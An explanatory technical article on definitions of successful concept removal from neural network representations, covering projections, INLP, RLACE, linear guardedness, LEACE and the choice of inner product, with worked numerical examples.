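# Definitions of successful concept removal from neural network representations

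## What does it mean to remove a concept from a representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a word, sentence or image, into a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the input's representation, written H. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. The word vectors in some early experiments on bias have 300 dimensions, and the representations in the standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, have 768. No one assigns meanings to the individual numbers, but people can often determine familiar properties from the whole vector, such as whether a verb is singular or plural.

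A concept, written C, is a labelled property with a finite set of values. For example, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the grammatical number of English verbs three values: singular ("walks"), plural ("walk") and not applicable ("consternation"). Each label applies to a word in its context, since "walked" can be singular or plural.

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means trying to edit H so that it no longer carries C but is otherwise unchanged. One purpose is to reduce bias. For example, a program that screens job applications should not use the applicant's gender. Another is to protect sensitive attributes. Hospitals increasingly share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies a case where the recipients are supposed to detect a collapsed lung from chest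 X-rays but could also infer whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. Researchers also remove a concept to find out whether a network relies on it, by checking what the network does worse without it.

### The linear subspace hypothesis

Most removal methods assume something about where in a vector a concept is encoded. This assumption goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which studied word vectors computed from Google News text. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences. They could then split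 any word vector into a part along this gender direction and a remainder, and delete the gender part from words like "nurse" that ought to be neutral.

They claimed only that a subspace of few dimensions captures much of the gender bias in these vectors. (A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin.) Later work extended the claim to concepts in general and strengthened "much" to "all". In the form that Guerner and colleagues use, the linear subspace hypothesis is that all the information a language model's representations hold about a concept lies in some linear subspace. The stronger claim matters for concept removal because deleting the subspace cannot remove the concept completely if some of that information lies outside it.

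The hypothesis is empirical, and evidence for one concept in one model does not automatically apply to another concept or model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the closely related idea that networks represent features as directions. It distinguishes a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle fits inside a plane, so this example rules out a single direction for the day of the week but not a two-dimensional concept subspace.

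### Projections

A projection can delete a subspace. It is a linear map P that gives the same result whether applied once or twice (P² = P). The vectors that P sends to zero form its kernel, or null space. To remove a concept, one chooses a P whose kernel is the concept subspace. P then keeps the part of each representation in the remaining subspace, while the complementary map I − P, where I is the identity, keeps only the concept part.

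When the concept subspace is a single direction, with unit vector u, the formula is

P = I − uuᵀ.

The number uᵀh measures how far a vector h extends along u, and P subtracts that multiple of u from h. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then uᵀh = 2, the part of h along u is (1.2, 1.6), and Ph = (0.8, −0.6). The vector (5, 5) differs from h only along u, so P also maps it to (0.8, −0.6). P removes the direction u in the sense that it maps all vectors that differ only along u to the same point.

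This projection is orthogonal. It sends each vector to the nearest point of the remaining subspace, and its matrix is symmetric. An oblique projection maps onto the same subspace, but along a direction that is not perpendicular to it. The formula becomes I − vuᵀ, where v is any vector with uᵀv = 1. With v = (0, 1.25), h goes to (2, −1.5). The result again has no component along u, and the first coordinate is unchanged, but h moves a distance of 2.5, compared with 2 under the orthogonal projection. Early removal methods routinely used orthogonal projections, whereas LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) generally uses an oblique one.

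### Information in bits

Researchers use geometry to describe how a map changes vectors, and information theory to describe how it changes the information those vectors contain about the concept. Four ideas from information theory are enough for this.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

Ent(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

(Most texts write entropy as H, but here H already stands for the representation.) A label that is equally likely to be singular or plural has an entropy of 1 bit. If 70% of cases are singular, the entropy is 0.88 bits.

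Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing another variable:

I(C;H) = Σ p(c,h) log₂ [ p(c,h) / (p(c) p(h)) ].

The mutual information I(C;H) is zero exactly when C and H are independent. Suppose C is a number label split evenly between two values, and the only information H contains about C is a binary signal that matches the label 90% of the time for each value. Then I(C;H) is 0.53 bits.

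Conditional mutual information is what one variable adds about another for someone who already knows a third. With X for the next word,

I(X;H | C) = Σ p(x,h,c) log₂ [ p(x,h | c) / (p(x | c) p(h | c)) ].

Suppose the next word X is equally likely to be "walks", "walk", "goes" or "go", and the representation H determines it exactly. Then I(X;H) is 2 bits, but I(X;H | C) is only 1 bit, because once the grammatical number C is known, only the choice between the verbs "walk" and "go" remains.

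By the data-processing inequality, I(C; f(H)) ≤ I(C; H) for any function f. If H contains 0.53 bits of information about number, a later layer that receives only H cannot contain 0.54. Belrose and colleagues use this to justify removal, because a model whose hidden states contain no information about a concept cannot have any in its output. If f is invertible, applying f and then its inverse recovers H, so f(H) contains as much information about C as H does. An invertible map can therefore change a representation greatly without removing any information about C. A linear map that reduces the information must map some nonzero vectors to zero.

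### Probing classifiers, and removal built from them

Researchers can't compute I(C;H) exactly for a real network because they don't know the distribution of its vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions. Instead, they usually train a probing classifier, a second and typically small model that predicts C from H, while keeping the original network fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property.

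A probe's accuracy is a rough estimate of how much information about a concept a representation contains. An accuracy of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The estimate also depends on the choice of probe. Belinkov reports work by Hewitt and Liang in which nonlinear probes did well even on random labels, which they could only have memorised. A weak probe, on the other hand, can miss information. Even a sound estimate doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, since the network and the probe were trained separately and for different tasks.

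*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses linear classifiers, or probes, to remove a concept C from representations H. INLP trains a probe to predict C, then projects H onto the kernel of the probe's weights so that the probe can no longer predict C. It then trains a new probe on the projected representations and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

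*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) used INLP to remove concepts from BERT's final representations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. In the easier version of the task, where the word is visible in the input, removing fine-grained part-of-speech information took 585 directions and reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions reduced it only to 56.5%, so much of the loss depended on which directions INLP chose, not just how many. A concept can also be easy to detect in a representation but matter very little to the network's predictions. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for the best constant guess, yet removing phrase boundaries left word prediction at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. With the word masked, as in BERT's own training, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

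### Two demands

In the same experiment, INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove syntactic dependency labels (roughly, the grammatical role of each word, such as subject or object). Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues then supplied the true labels alongside the stripped vectors and retrained the output layer. This brought accuracy back to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had removed other information too.

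Successful removal must therefore eliminate the concept while preserving everything else in the representation. Meeting only one of these requirements is of little use. The zero map, P = 0, sends every representation to the same point, so I(C;PH) = 0 and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept, but all other information is lost too. The identity map, P = I, preserves everything, including the concept.

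Useful methods lie somewhere between these extremes, as an experiment in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) illustrates. Its method, RLACE, treats removal as a game between a linear predictor and an orthogonal projection P of fixed rank. The predictor's weights minimise the loss in predicting C from PH, and the projection maximises that loss. Because the set of such projections is hard to search, RLACE optimises over a larger set that also includes averages of projections. The paper compares RLACE with INLP on BERT vectors of short biographies from the web. The aim is to remove the person's gender and keep their profession.

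| Map | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no removal) | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| Zero map (most common label) | 53.5 | 30.0 |

By these two measures, RLACE is close to ideal, because it reduces gender accuracy to the level of guessing and lowers profession accuracy by about a quarter of a point. INLP does the same for gender accuracy, but it removes a hundred directions and lowers profession accuracy by about seven points.

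Both measures are narrow, though. Profession is only one of many things someone might want to keep, and whether a concept counts as gone depends on the classifier used to look for it. In tests on ordinary word vectors, INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues still got 85.0% with a small nonlinear network. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%.

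Researchers were removing concepts from representations for several years before they formally defined success. After Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted their gender direction, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, recovered gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words and concluded that such methods mostly hide the bias. INLP and then RLACE adopted a harder test, in which a newly trained linear classifier should fail to predict the concept, but users of such methods tended to assume that passing it would also keep the concept out of any later classifier's decisions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, pointed out this assumption and replaced the informal test with a formal criterion. The following year, Belrose and colleagues derived the exact conditions for linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor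 of the concept beats the best constant guess, and Guerner and colleagues proposed four criteria that also cover what the removal must leave intact. More recent methods also target nonlinear predictors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tracks how much usefulness a representation loses as the erasure proceeds, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for a representation statistically independent of the concept.

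## When can no linear classifier recover the concept?

INLP stops when one newly trained linear probe fails to beat guessing, but a different linear probe might still succeed. A definition of successful removal therefore has to cover all linear probes. It also has to specify what counts as beating a guess. If the measure is loss, as in most of the theory, removal succeeds exactly when all classes have the same mean representation, but equal means are not enough if the measure is accuracy.

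### V-information and guardedness

The mutual information I(C;H) counts everything that H reveals about C, including what only an elaborate computation could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing. They therefore defined information relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor f in V takes a representation and outputs a probability for each value of C. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family can reach:

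Ent_V(C | H) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(C | H) ].

Ent_V(C) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(H → C) = Ent_V(C) − Ent_V(C | H).

The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because the measure is not symmetric. C may be easy to predict from H even when H is hard to predict from C. For every distribution that a predictor in the family can output, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution whatever the input. Linear models meet this condition because their weights can be zero. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative and that it is zero whenever H and C are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

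Restricting the family also makes it possible to estimate the quantity from data. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error for a family of limited complexity whose log-probabilities are bounded. With N samples, the bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it.

Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, built their definition of successful removal on this measure. A map P ε-guards H against C with respect to V if

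I_V(PH → C) < ε.

They were mainly interested in log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For this family, V-information can be far below mutual information. Suppose singular and plural verbs are equally common, and H is a single number that is 0 for plural verbs and 1 or −1 with equal probability for singular verbs. H determines C, so I(C;H) is 1 bit. But a log-linear model's log-odds are a linear function of h, so any improvement in its predictions at 1 or −1 is outweighed by worse predictions at the other value. The model does best by ignoring h and giving each class a probability of 50%, so the V-information is zero.

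Squaring H would move the singular verbs to 1 and leave the plural ones at 0, which would raise the V-information to 1 bit. Transforming a representation can therefore increase its V-information, although by the data-processing inequality it can never increase mutual information. This is why guarding one layer against linear probes does not guard the layers that a network computes from it.

### Linear guardedness and its equivalents

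In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues extended the definition from log loss to all convex losses. A loss L(s, c) is the penalty for predicting s when the true class is c. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. The predictors are the functions f(h) = Mh + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants.

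H linearly guards C if, for every nonnegative convex loss, no other representation would give the best linear predictor of C a higher expected loss. Every predictor is constant on a representation that is always zero, so H meets this definition exactly when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

Belrose and colleagues prove that five conditions are equivalent, provided that H has a finite mean and each class has positive probability:

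1. H linearly guards C.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
3. All classes have the same mean, E[H | C = c] = E[H] for every c.
4. Every coordinate of H has zero covariance with the indicator of every class (a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise).
5. Every linear predictor satisfies statistical parity with respect to C.

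The theorem is useful because conditions 1 and 2 involve infinitely many predictors and losses, while condition 3 only requires comparing a few averages.

### Why equal means are necessary and sufficient

The proof that equal means suffice rests on Jensen's inequality: the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Take any convex loss and any linear predictor f(h) = Mh + b, and apply the inequality within each class:

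E[L(f(H), C)] = Σ p(c) E[ L(f(H), c) | C = c ]

≥ Σ p(c) L( E[f(H) | C = c], c )

= Σ p(c) L( M E[H | C = c] + b, c )

= Σ p(c) L( M E[H] + b, c ).

The third line holds because f is linear, and the fourth because the class means are equal. The fourth line is the expected loss of a predictor that outputs M E[H] + b for every input. So for every linear predictor there is a constant predictor that does at least as well. Replacing each vector with the mean of its class never increases a linear predictor's expected loss, and when the class means are equal, it makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor can't tell the classes apart.

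The example with singular verbs at ±1 and plural verbs at 0 illustrates the inequality. Both classes have mean 0. With squared error and the labels coded as 1 and −1, the predictor mh + b has an expected loss of 1 + b² + m²/2, which is smallest when m = b = 0.

For the converse, log loss alone is enough. Suppose that no linear predictor has a lower expected log loss than the best constant predictor, which gives each class its overall frequency p(c). Then a small change to the weights cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. The derivative of log loss with respect to the score of class c is the predicted probability of c, minus 1 if c is the true class. Since the weights multiply H, the condition is

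E[ (p(c) − 1[C = c]) H ] = 0,

where 1[C = c] is the indicator of class c. The expectation of 1[C = c] H is p(c) E[H | C = c], so this becomes p(c) E[H] = p(c) E[H | C = c]. Dividing by p(c) gives equal means.

Together, the two halves imply that if log-linear probes can extract exactly zero V-information, then every linear probe fails under every convex loss. The definition in *LEACE* is therefore equivalent to ε-guardedness for log-linear models when ε = 0, although it looks much stronger.

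### A test for a linear map

Condition 4 turns the theorem into a test for a given map P. The covariance between coordinate i of H and the indicator of class j is

Cov(Hᵢ, Cⱼ) = p(j) ( E[Hᵢ | C = j] − E[Hᵢ] ),

so the covariances are all zero exactly when the class means are equal. Covariance also passes through linear maps: Cov(PH, C) = P Cov(H, C). Therefore PH linearly guards C exactly when P sends every column of the matrix Cov(H, C) to zero, that is, when the columns lie in the kernel of P. Adding a constant vector after applying P makes no difference.

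Take two equally common classes with means (0, 0) and (3, 4). The covariance of H with the indicator of the second class is 0.5 × ((3, 4) − (1.5, 2)) = (0.75, 1), which points in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The orthogonal projection that deletes this direction, P = I − uuᵀ, has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Applying it to the second mean gives

P(3, 4) = (0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4, −0.48 × 3 + 0.36 × 4) = (0, 0).

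P leaves the first mean at (0, 0), so the two means coincide and PH linearly guards C. This result doesn't depend on the shape or spread of the classes. Deleting the first coordinate instead would leave the means at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and a linear predictor could still use the second coordinate.

INLP can make this kind of mistake because it deletes the direction its probe relies on, which may not be the direction between the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the SVMs that INLP uses as probes. When an SVM can separate the classes, only the points at their edges determine its boundary, so the means can still differ after the projection, and the next probe detects the difference.

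The covariance test also limits how many dimensions need to be deleted. The class indicators always add up to 1, so the columns of Cov(H, C) add up to zero, and with k classes they span at most k − 1 directions. For 18 part-of-speech tags, this means deleting at most 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues ran INLP on the same task, it deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

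The test constrains only the kernel of P. The map can send the remaining vectors to any subspace of the right dimension, and LEACE uses the subspace that keeps the change as small as possible.

### Three earlier methods that pass the test

Three methods from before the theorem satisfied it. The simplest is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed for two classes. It subtracts one class mean from the other and deletes the resulting direction, as in the example above. They tested it on 300-dimensional word vectors for 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words. One projection reduced an SVM's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. Mean projection also disturbed other words less, changing 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, compared with 43 for INLP.

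Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, uses a singular value decomposition of Cov(H, C) to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, then deletes the top ones. It guarantees linear guardedness if it deletes as many directions as the rank of Cov(H, C). With two classes, the rank is at most 1 and SAL is the same as mean projection.

For the third method, Fair PCA, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, looked for the projection onto a given number of dimensions that best approximates the data while hiding a person's demographic group. Ideally, no function of the projected data would depend on the group. A linear projection with this property may not exist, so they considered only linear functions and required these to be uncorrelated with the group instead of independent of it. They showed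 that this relaxed requirement is equivalent to equal group means. The later theorem added that the requirement rules out any gain under any convex loss, and that no weaker requirement does.

Kleindessner and colleagues also identified a case in which the relaxed condition is as strong as the original. If each group follows a Gaussian distribution and the groups share the same covariance matrix, they can differ only in their means, so equalising the means makes them identical and no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart. When the researchers instead gave two Gaussian groups in ten dimensions very different covariance matrices, the groups were still visibly different after Fair PCA. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) takes equal class means as the condition for linear erasure and goes on to match the entire distributions of the classes.

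### Equal means do not limit accuracy

A classifier's error rate is also an expected loss, with a penalty of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. This loss is not convex, because a prediction that is wrong by a wide margin gets the same penalty as one that is barely wrong. The theorem therefore does not apply to it.

Suppose H is a single number and two classes are equally common. In class A, H is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B, H is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The mean of H in class A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the mean in class B is also 0. Because the means are equal, H linearly guards the class, but the rule "answer A if H is positive" is still right 90% of the time.

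Minimising a convex loss does not find this rule because convex losses penalise its mistakes so heavily. For example, suppose a log-linear predictor has log-odds of mh for class A. At m = 0 it ignores h and has an expected log loss of 1 bit. The loss rises to 1.02 bits at m = 0.1 and 1.71 bits at m = 1, because the predictor assigns high probability to the wrong class for the points at −9 and 9. But every predictor with positive m makes the same decisions, so its accuracy is always 90%.

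Rarer and more distant outliers increase the discrepancy. If class A sits at 1 with probability 0.99 and at −99 with probability 0.01, and class B is again its mirror image, the accuracy is 99%. It can't reach 100% while the class means are equal, because a linear score that separated the classes perfectly would also separate their means. The discrepancy can also occur without outliers. If the singular verbs are at ±1 and the plural ones at 0, the rule "answer singular if h is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time.

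A standard audit would not reveal any of this. As He and colleagues point out, a logistic probe fitted to the optimum on guarded data gives every input the same score. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other) is therefore exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. In the 90% example, ranking the points by h gives an AUROC of 0.81. A chance-level result from a logistic probe is thus evidence that the class means match, but a linear rule chosen in another way may still do much better. The same caution applies to mean projection's 50.6%, since SVMs also minimise a convex loss.

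Haghighatkhah and colleagues judged removal by accuracy. Because outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class, they proposed a second method that replaces the means with Tukey medians. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on one side of any hyperplane through it, counting those on the hyperplane, and a Tukey median is a point of maximum depth. After the method deletes the direction between the two classes' medians, every linear classifier must make at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two medians' depths.

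This guarantee holds for any data, but it is weak in high dimensions. A class of n points in d dimensions always has a Tukey median of depth at least n/(d + 1). For two classes of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, that guarantees only 25 mistakes out of 15,000. The authors also construct data on which some linear classifier makes at most 25 mistakes whichever direction is deleted, so no other way of choosing a single direction could guarantee more. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and the authors recommend mean projection in practice.

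### Guardedness defined by accuracy

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an accuracy-based definition alongside the one based on V-information. Let Acc_V(C | H) be the highest accuracy that any predictor in V achieves when it answers with its most probable class, and let Acc_V(C) be the accuracy of the best constant guess. P then ε-guards H against C in terms of accuracy if

Acc_V(C | PH) − Acc_V(C) < ε.

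In the 90% example, with P = I, the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the concept counts as removed only if the tolerance is above 0.4. The V-information for log-linear models is zero in the same example.

Their own motivating example was instead a predictor that always gives the correct class a probability just above one half. At 51%, its log loss is 0.97 bits, barely better than guessing, but its accuracy is perfect. One predictor's loss can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy, but this doesn't show that a whole family can have low V-information and high accuracy. An unrestricted log-linear family that contains this predictor also contains a version with the weights multiplied by 100, which gives the correct class a probability of about 98% and has a log loss of 0.03 bits. Scaling doesn't help in the 90% example, where larger weights only increase the loss.

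A representation can also satisfy the accuracy-based definition while still containing information about the concept. Suppose 90% of verbs are singular, and H is a binary feature that is 0 and 1 equally often. The share of singular verbs is 85% when H is 0 and 95% when H is 1. The best guess is "singular" either way, so H doesn't improve accuracy. H still provides 0.02 bits of information about whether the verb is singular, which a log-linear probe can use, and the mean of H differs between singular and plural verbs, so neither definition implies the other.

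With two equally common classes, the accuracy-based definition is weaker than full independence of H and C only if its tolerance ε is positive. If ε is zero, no threshold on any linear score can do better than 50%. None can do worse either, because reversing its answers would then beat 50%. Every linear score must therefore have the same distribution in both classes. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, H then has the same distribution in both classes, so H and C are independent.

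### What statistical parity means here

The name of the fifth equivalent condition, statistical parity, suggests a guarantee about decisions, because in fairness research the term usually means that a classifier gives a favourable answer equally often in every group. Kleindessner and colleagues define demographic parity, another name for this idea, as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | C = c) = Pr(Ŷ = 1), where Ŷ is the classifier's decision. The independence gap of Ravfogel and colleagues also compares how often a model makes each decision in the two groups.

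The appendix to *LEACE* uses a different definition. A function f satisfies statistical parity there if

E[f(H) | C = c] = E[f(H)] for every c.

For a linear predictor, f(H) is the score before any threshold, so the condition concerns average scores. Equal means imply this condition, because a linear predictor's average score equals its score at the average representation.

Two classes can have the same average score but receive very different decisions. In the 90% example, the score f(h) = h averages zero in both classes. If a positive score led to a job interview, 90% of class A and 10% of class B would get one.

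## Must the projection be orthogonal, and how small can the change be?

Guardedness constrains only the kernel of P, so one can choose its range (the vectors P can output) to change the representation as little as possible. INLP, mean projection and SAL all use orthogonal projections. These make the smallest change if every vector has to end up in the remaining subspace, but guardedness doesn't require that.

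### An example in two dimensions

Let A and C be independent coin flips, each equal to 1 or −1, and let H have the coordinates x₁ = A + C and x₂ = A. This example is from *LEACE*, with the coordinates swapped. H is equally likely to be (2, 1) or (0, −1) when C = 1, and (0, 1) or (−2, −1) when C = −1. Its covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its covariance with the concept C is (1, 0).

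By the covariance test, a guarding map must send (1, 0) to zero, so its output can depend only on x₂. It therefore has the form (x₁, x₂) → (ax₂, bx₂), and its mean squared change is

E[(ax₂ − x₁)²] + E[(bx₂ − x₂)²] = (a − 1)² + 1 + (b − 1)².

The orthogonal projection keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero (a = 0, b = 1), which gives a mean squared change of 2. The minimum is 1, at a = b = 1. This is the LEACE map, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).

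LEACE makes a smaller change because x₂ is independent of C but still helps to predict x₁. It replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂ instead of setting x₁ to zero, so all the outputs lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Moving each point to the nearest point on that diagonal would change the data even less, but it would leave the class means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear classifier could still distinguish the classes.

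LEACE's advantage depends on squaring the distances. LEACE moves all four points by 1, while the orthogonal projection moves two of them by 2 and leaves the others in place, so the average distance is 1 for both.

### The four steps of LEACE

Let K be the covariance matrix of H, and let R = K^(−1/2), the inverse of its symmetric square root. (If H doesn't vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) LEACE then works as follows:

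1. Centre the representation by subtracting its mean, E[H].
2. Whiten it by multiplying by R. The coordinates are now uncorrelated, and each has variance 1.
3. Orthogonally project away the columns of R Cov(H, C), the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the concept.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ to undo the whitening, and add the mean back.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions deleted in step 3, the whole procedure is

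h → h − R⁻¹QR(h − E[H]).

In the example, √5 R has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), so whitening sends the point (2, 1) to (3, 1)/√5. The concept direction (1, 0) becomes (2, −1)/√5, which has length 1. The whitened point's component along this direction is 1, and subtracting that component leaves (1, 2)/√5. Undoing the whitening gives (1, 1), as expected.

The projection in step 3 is orthogonal, but the complete map usually isn't, because whitening and unwhitening stretch the space unevenly. When the concept covariance lies along a single direction, LEACE is an orthogonal projection only if that direction is uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to it.

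The extra change from requiring an orthogonal projection therefore depends on these correlations. For a single unit direction u, the mean squared change is uᵀKu with the orthogonal projection and 1/(uᵀK⁻¹u) with LEACE. The first is all the variance along u, and the second is only the part that can't be predicted linearly from the perpendicular directions. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, deleting one of them orthogonally gives a mean squared change of 1, while LEACE gives 0.19.

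### Why one map is optimal for every inner product

An inner product on vectors has the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives no vector a negative squared length. With M = I, it gives ordinary Euclidean length. With M = K⁻¹, it measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The optimality theorem in *LEACE* assumes only that H has finite second moments. Among all affine maps PH + b that linearly guard C, LEACE minimises

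E[(PH + b − H)ᵀ M (PH + b − H)]

for every such M.

It may seem surprising that one map is best for so many measures of change. The reason is that the problem splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. Centre H and choose whitened coordinates G₁, G₂, … so that only the first few covary with the concept. Each original coordinate Hᵢ is a weighted sum of the G's, with weights rᵢⱼ, and an edited coordinate is another weighted sum, with weights aᵢⱼ. Because the G's are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change in coordinate i is

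(aᵢ₁ − rᵢ₁)² + (aᵢ₂ − rᵢ₂)² + …

Guardedness requires the weights on the first few G's to be zero. The best choice is to leave the other weights unchanged, as LEACE does.

The same map therefore minimises the change in every coordinate at once. It still minimises the total if an inner product weights the first coordinate ten times as heavily as the second. If the inner product contains cross terms, rotating the axes turns it into a weighted sum of squares, and the same argument applies along the new axes.

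Oracle LEACE, a variant by Belrose and colleagues, can make a smaller change because it uses the label of each input. It shifts all representations in a class by the same amount, so that the class mean equals the overall mean. No other edit that removes the covariance changes H less. For a binary concept, LEACE's mean squared change is the oracle's divided by R², the share of the variance in C that a linear regression on H explains. In the example, x₁ − x₂ equals C, so R² is 1 and the two changes are the same. If R² were 1/4, LEACE's mean squared change would be four times the oracle's.

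In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive a similar shift for steering, which aims to move one class, such as toxic text, onto another, which stays unchanged. The smallest edit that equalises the means again adds the difference between the two means to every member of the class being moved. When the classes are equally common, the mean squared change is twice as large as when both classes move halfway.

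### What orthogonality presupposes

Orthogonality depends on the coordinates, and the coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why for the last layer of a language model. The model gives each word x an output vector oₓ, and for a representation h, the probability that x comes next is proportional to exp(hᵀoₓ). If we replace each oₓ with Aoₓ and each h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh, where A is any invertible matrix, all the products hᵀoₓ stay the same, and so do the probabilities. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it has the same value in both sets of coordinates. But two vectors that are perpendicular in one set may be at 45 degrees in the other.

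In the two-dimensional example, replace the coordinates with y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and the concept covariance still lies along (1, 0). The orthogonal projection now sets y₁ to zero, which in the original coordinates replaces x₁ with x₂, as the LEACE map does. Orthogonally deleting the concept direction can therefore make different edits to two models that give identical predictions. LEACE makes the same edit in both because it is optimal for every inner product, and a change of coordinates only replaces one inner product with another.

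*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve angles and orthogonality. Any invertible affine change preserves spans and ranks, and therefore guardedness. How freely the coordinates can be changed depends on where in the network one reads the representation. Inside an attention head, for example, any invertible change to the query vectors can be offset by a matching change to the key vectors, leaving the output the same. That change doesn't affect the vectors passed between layers, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

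### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that reflects the meaning of concepts. They call two binary concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English–French and male–female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not separable. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal, where a direction is a difference between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king".

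Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of very many concepts, so Park and colleagues derive a formula that needs only the output vectors. They assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with directions that form a basis. They also assume that the positions of a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary along two separable concepts are independent (the proof needs only that they are uncorrelated). For example, knowing that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary, not ordinary text, where the two could easily be correlated.

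These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1. The inner product of two vectors a and b in the output space is then

aᵀ Cov(O)⁻¹ b,

where O is the output vector of a random word. This amounts to whitening the output vectors, whereas LEACE whitens the representations.

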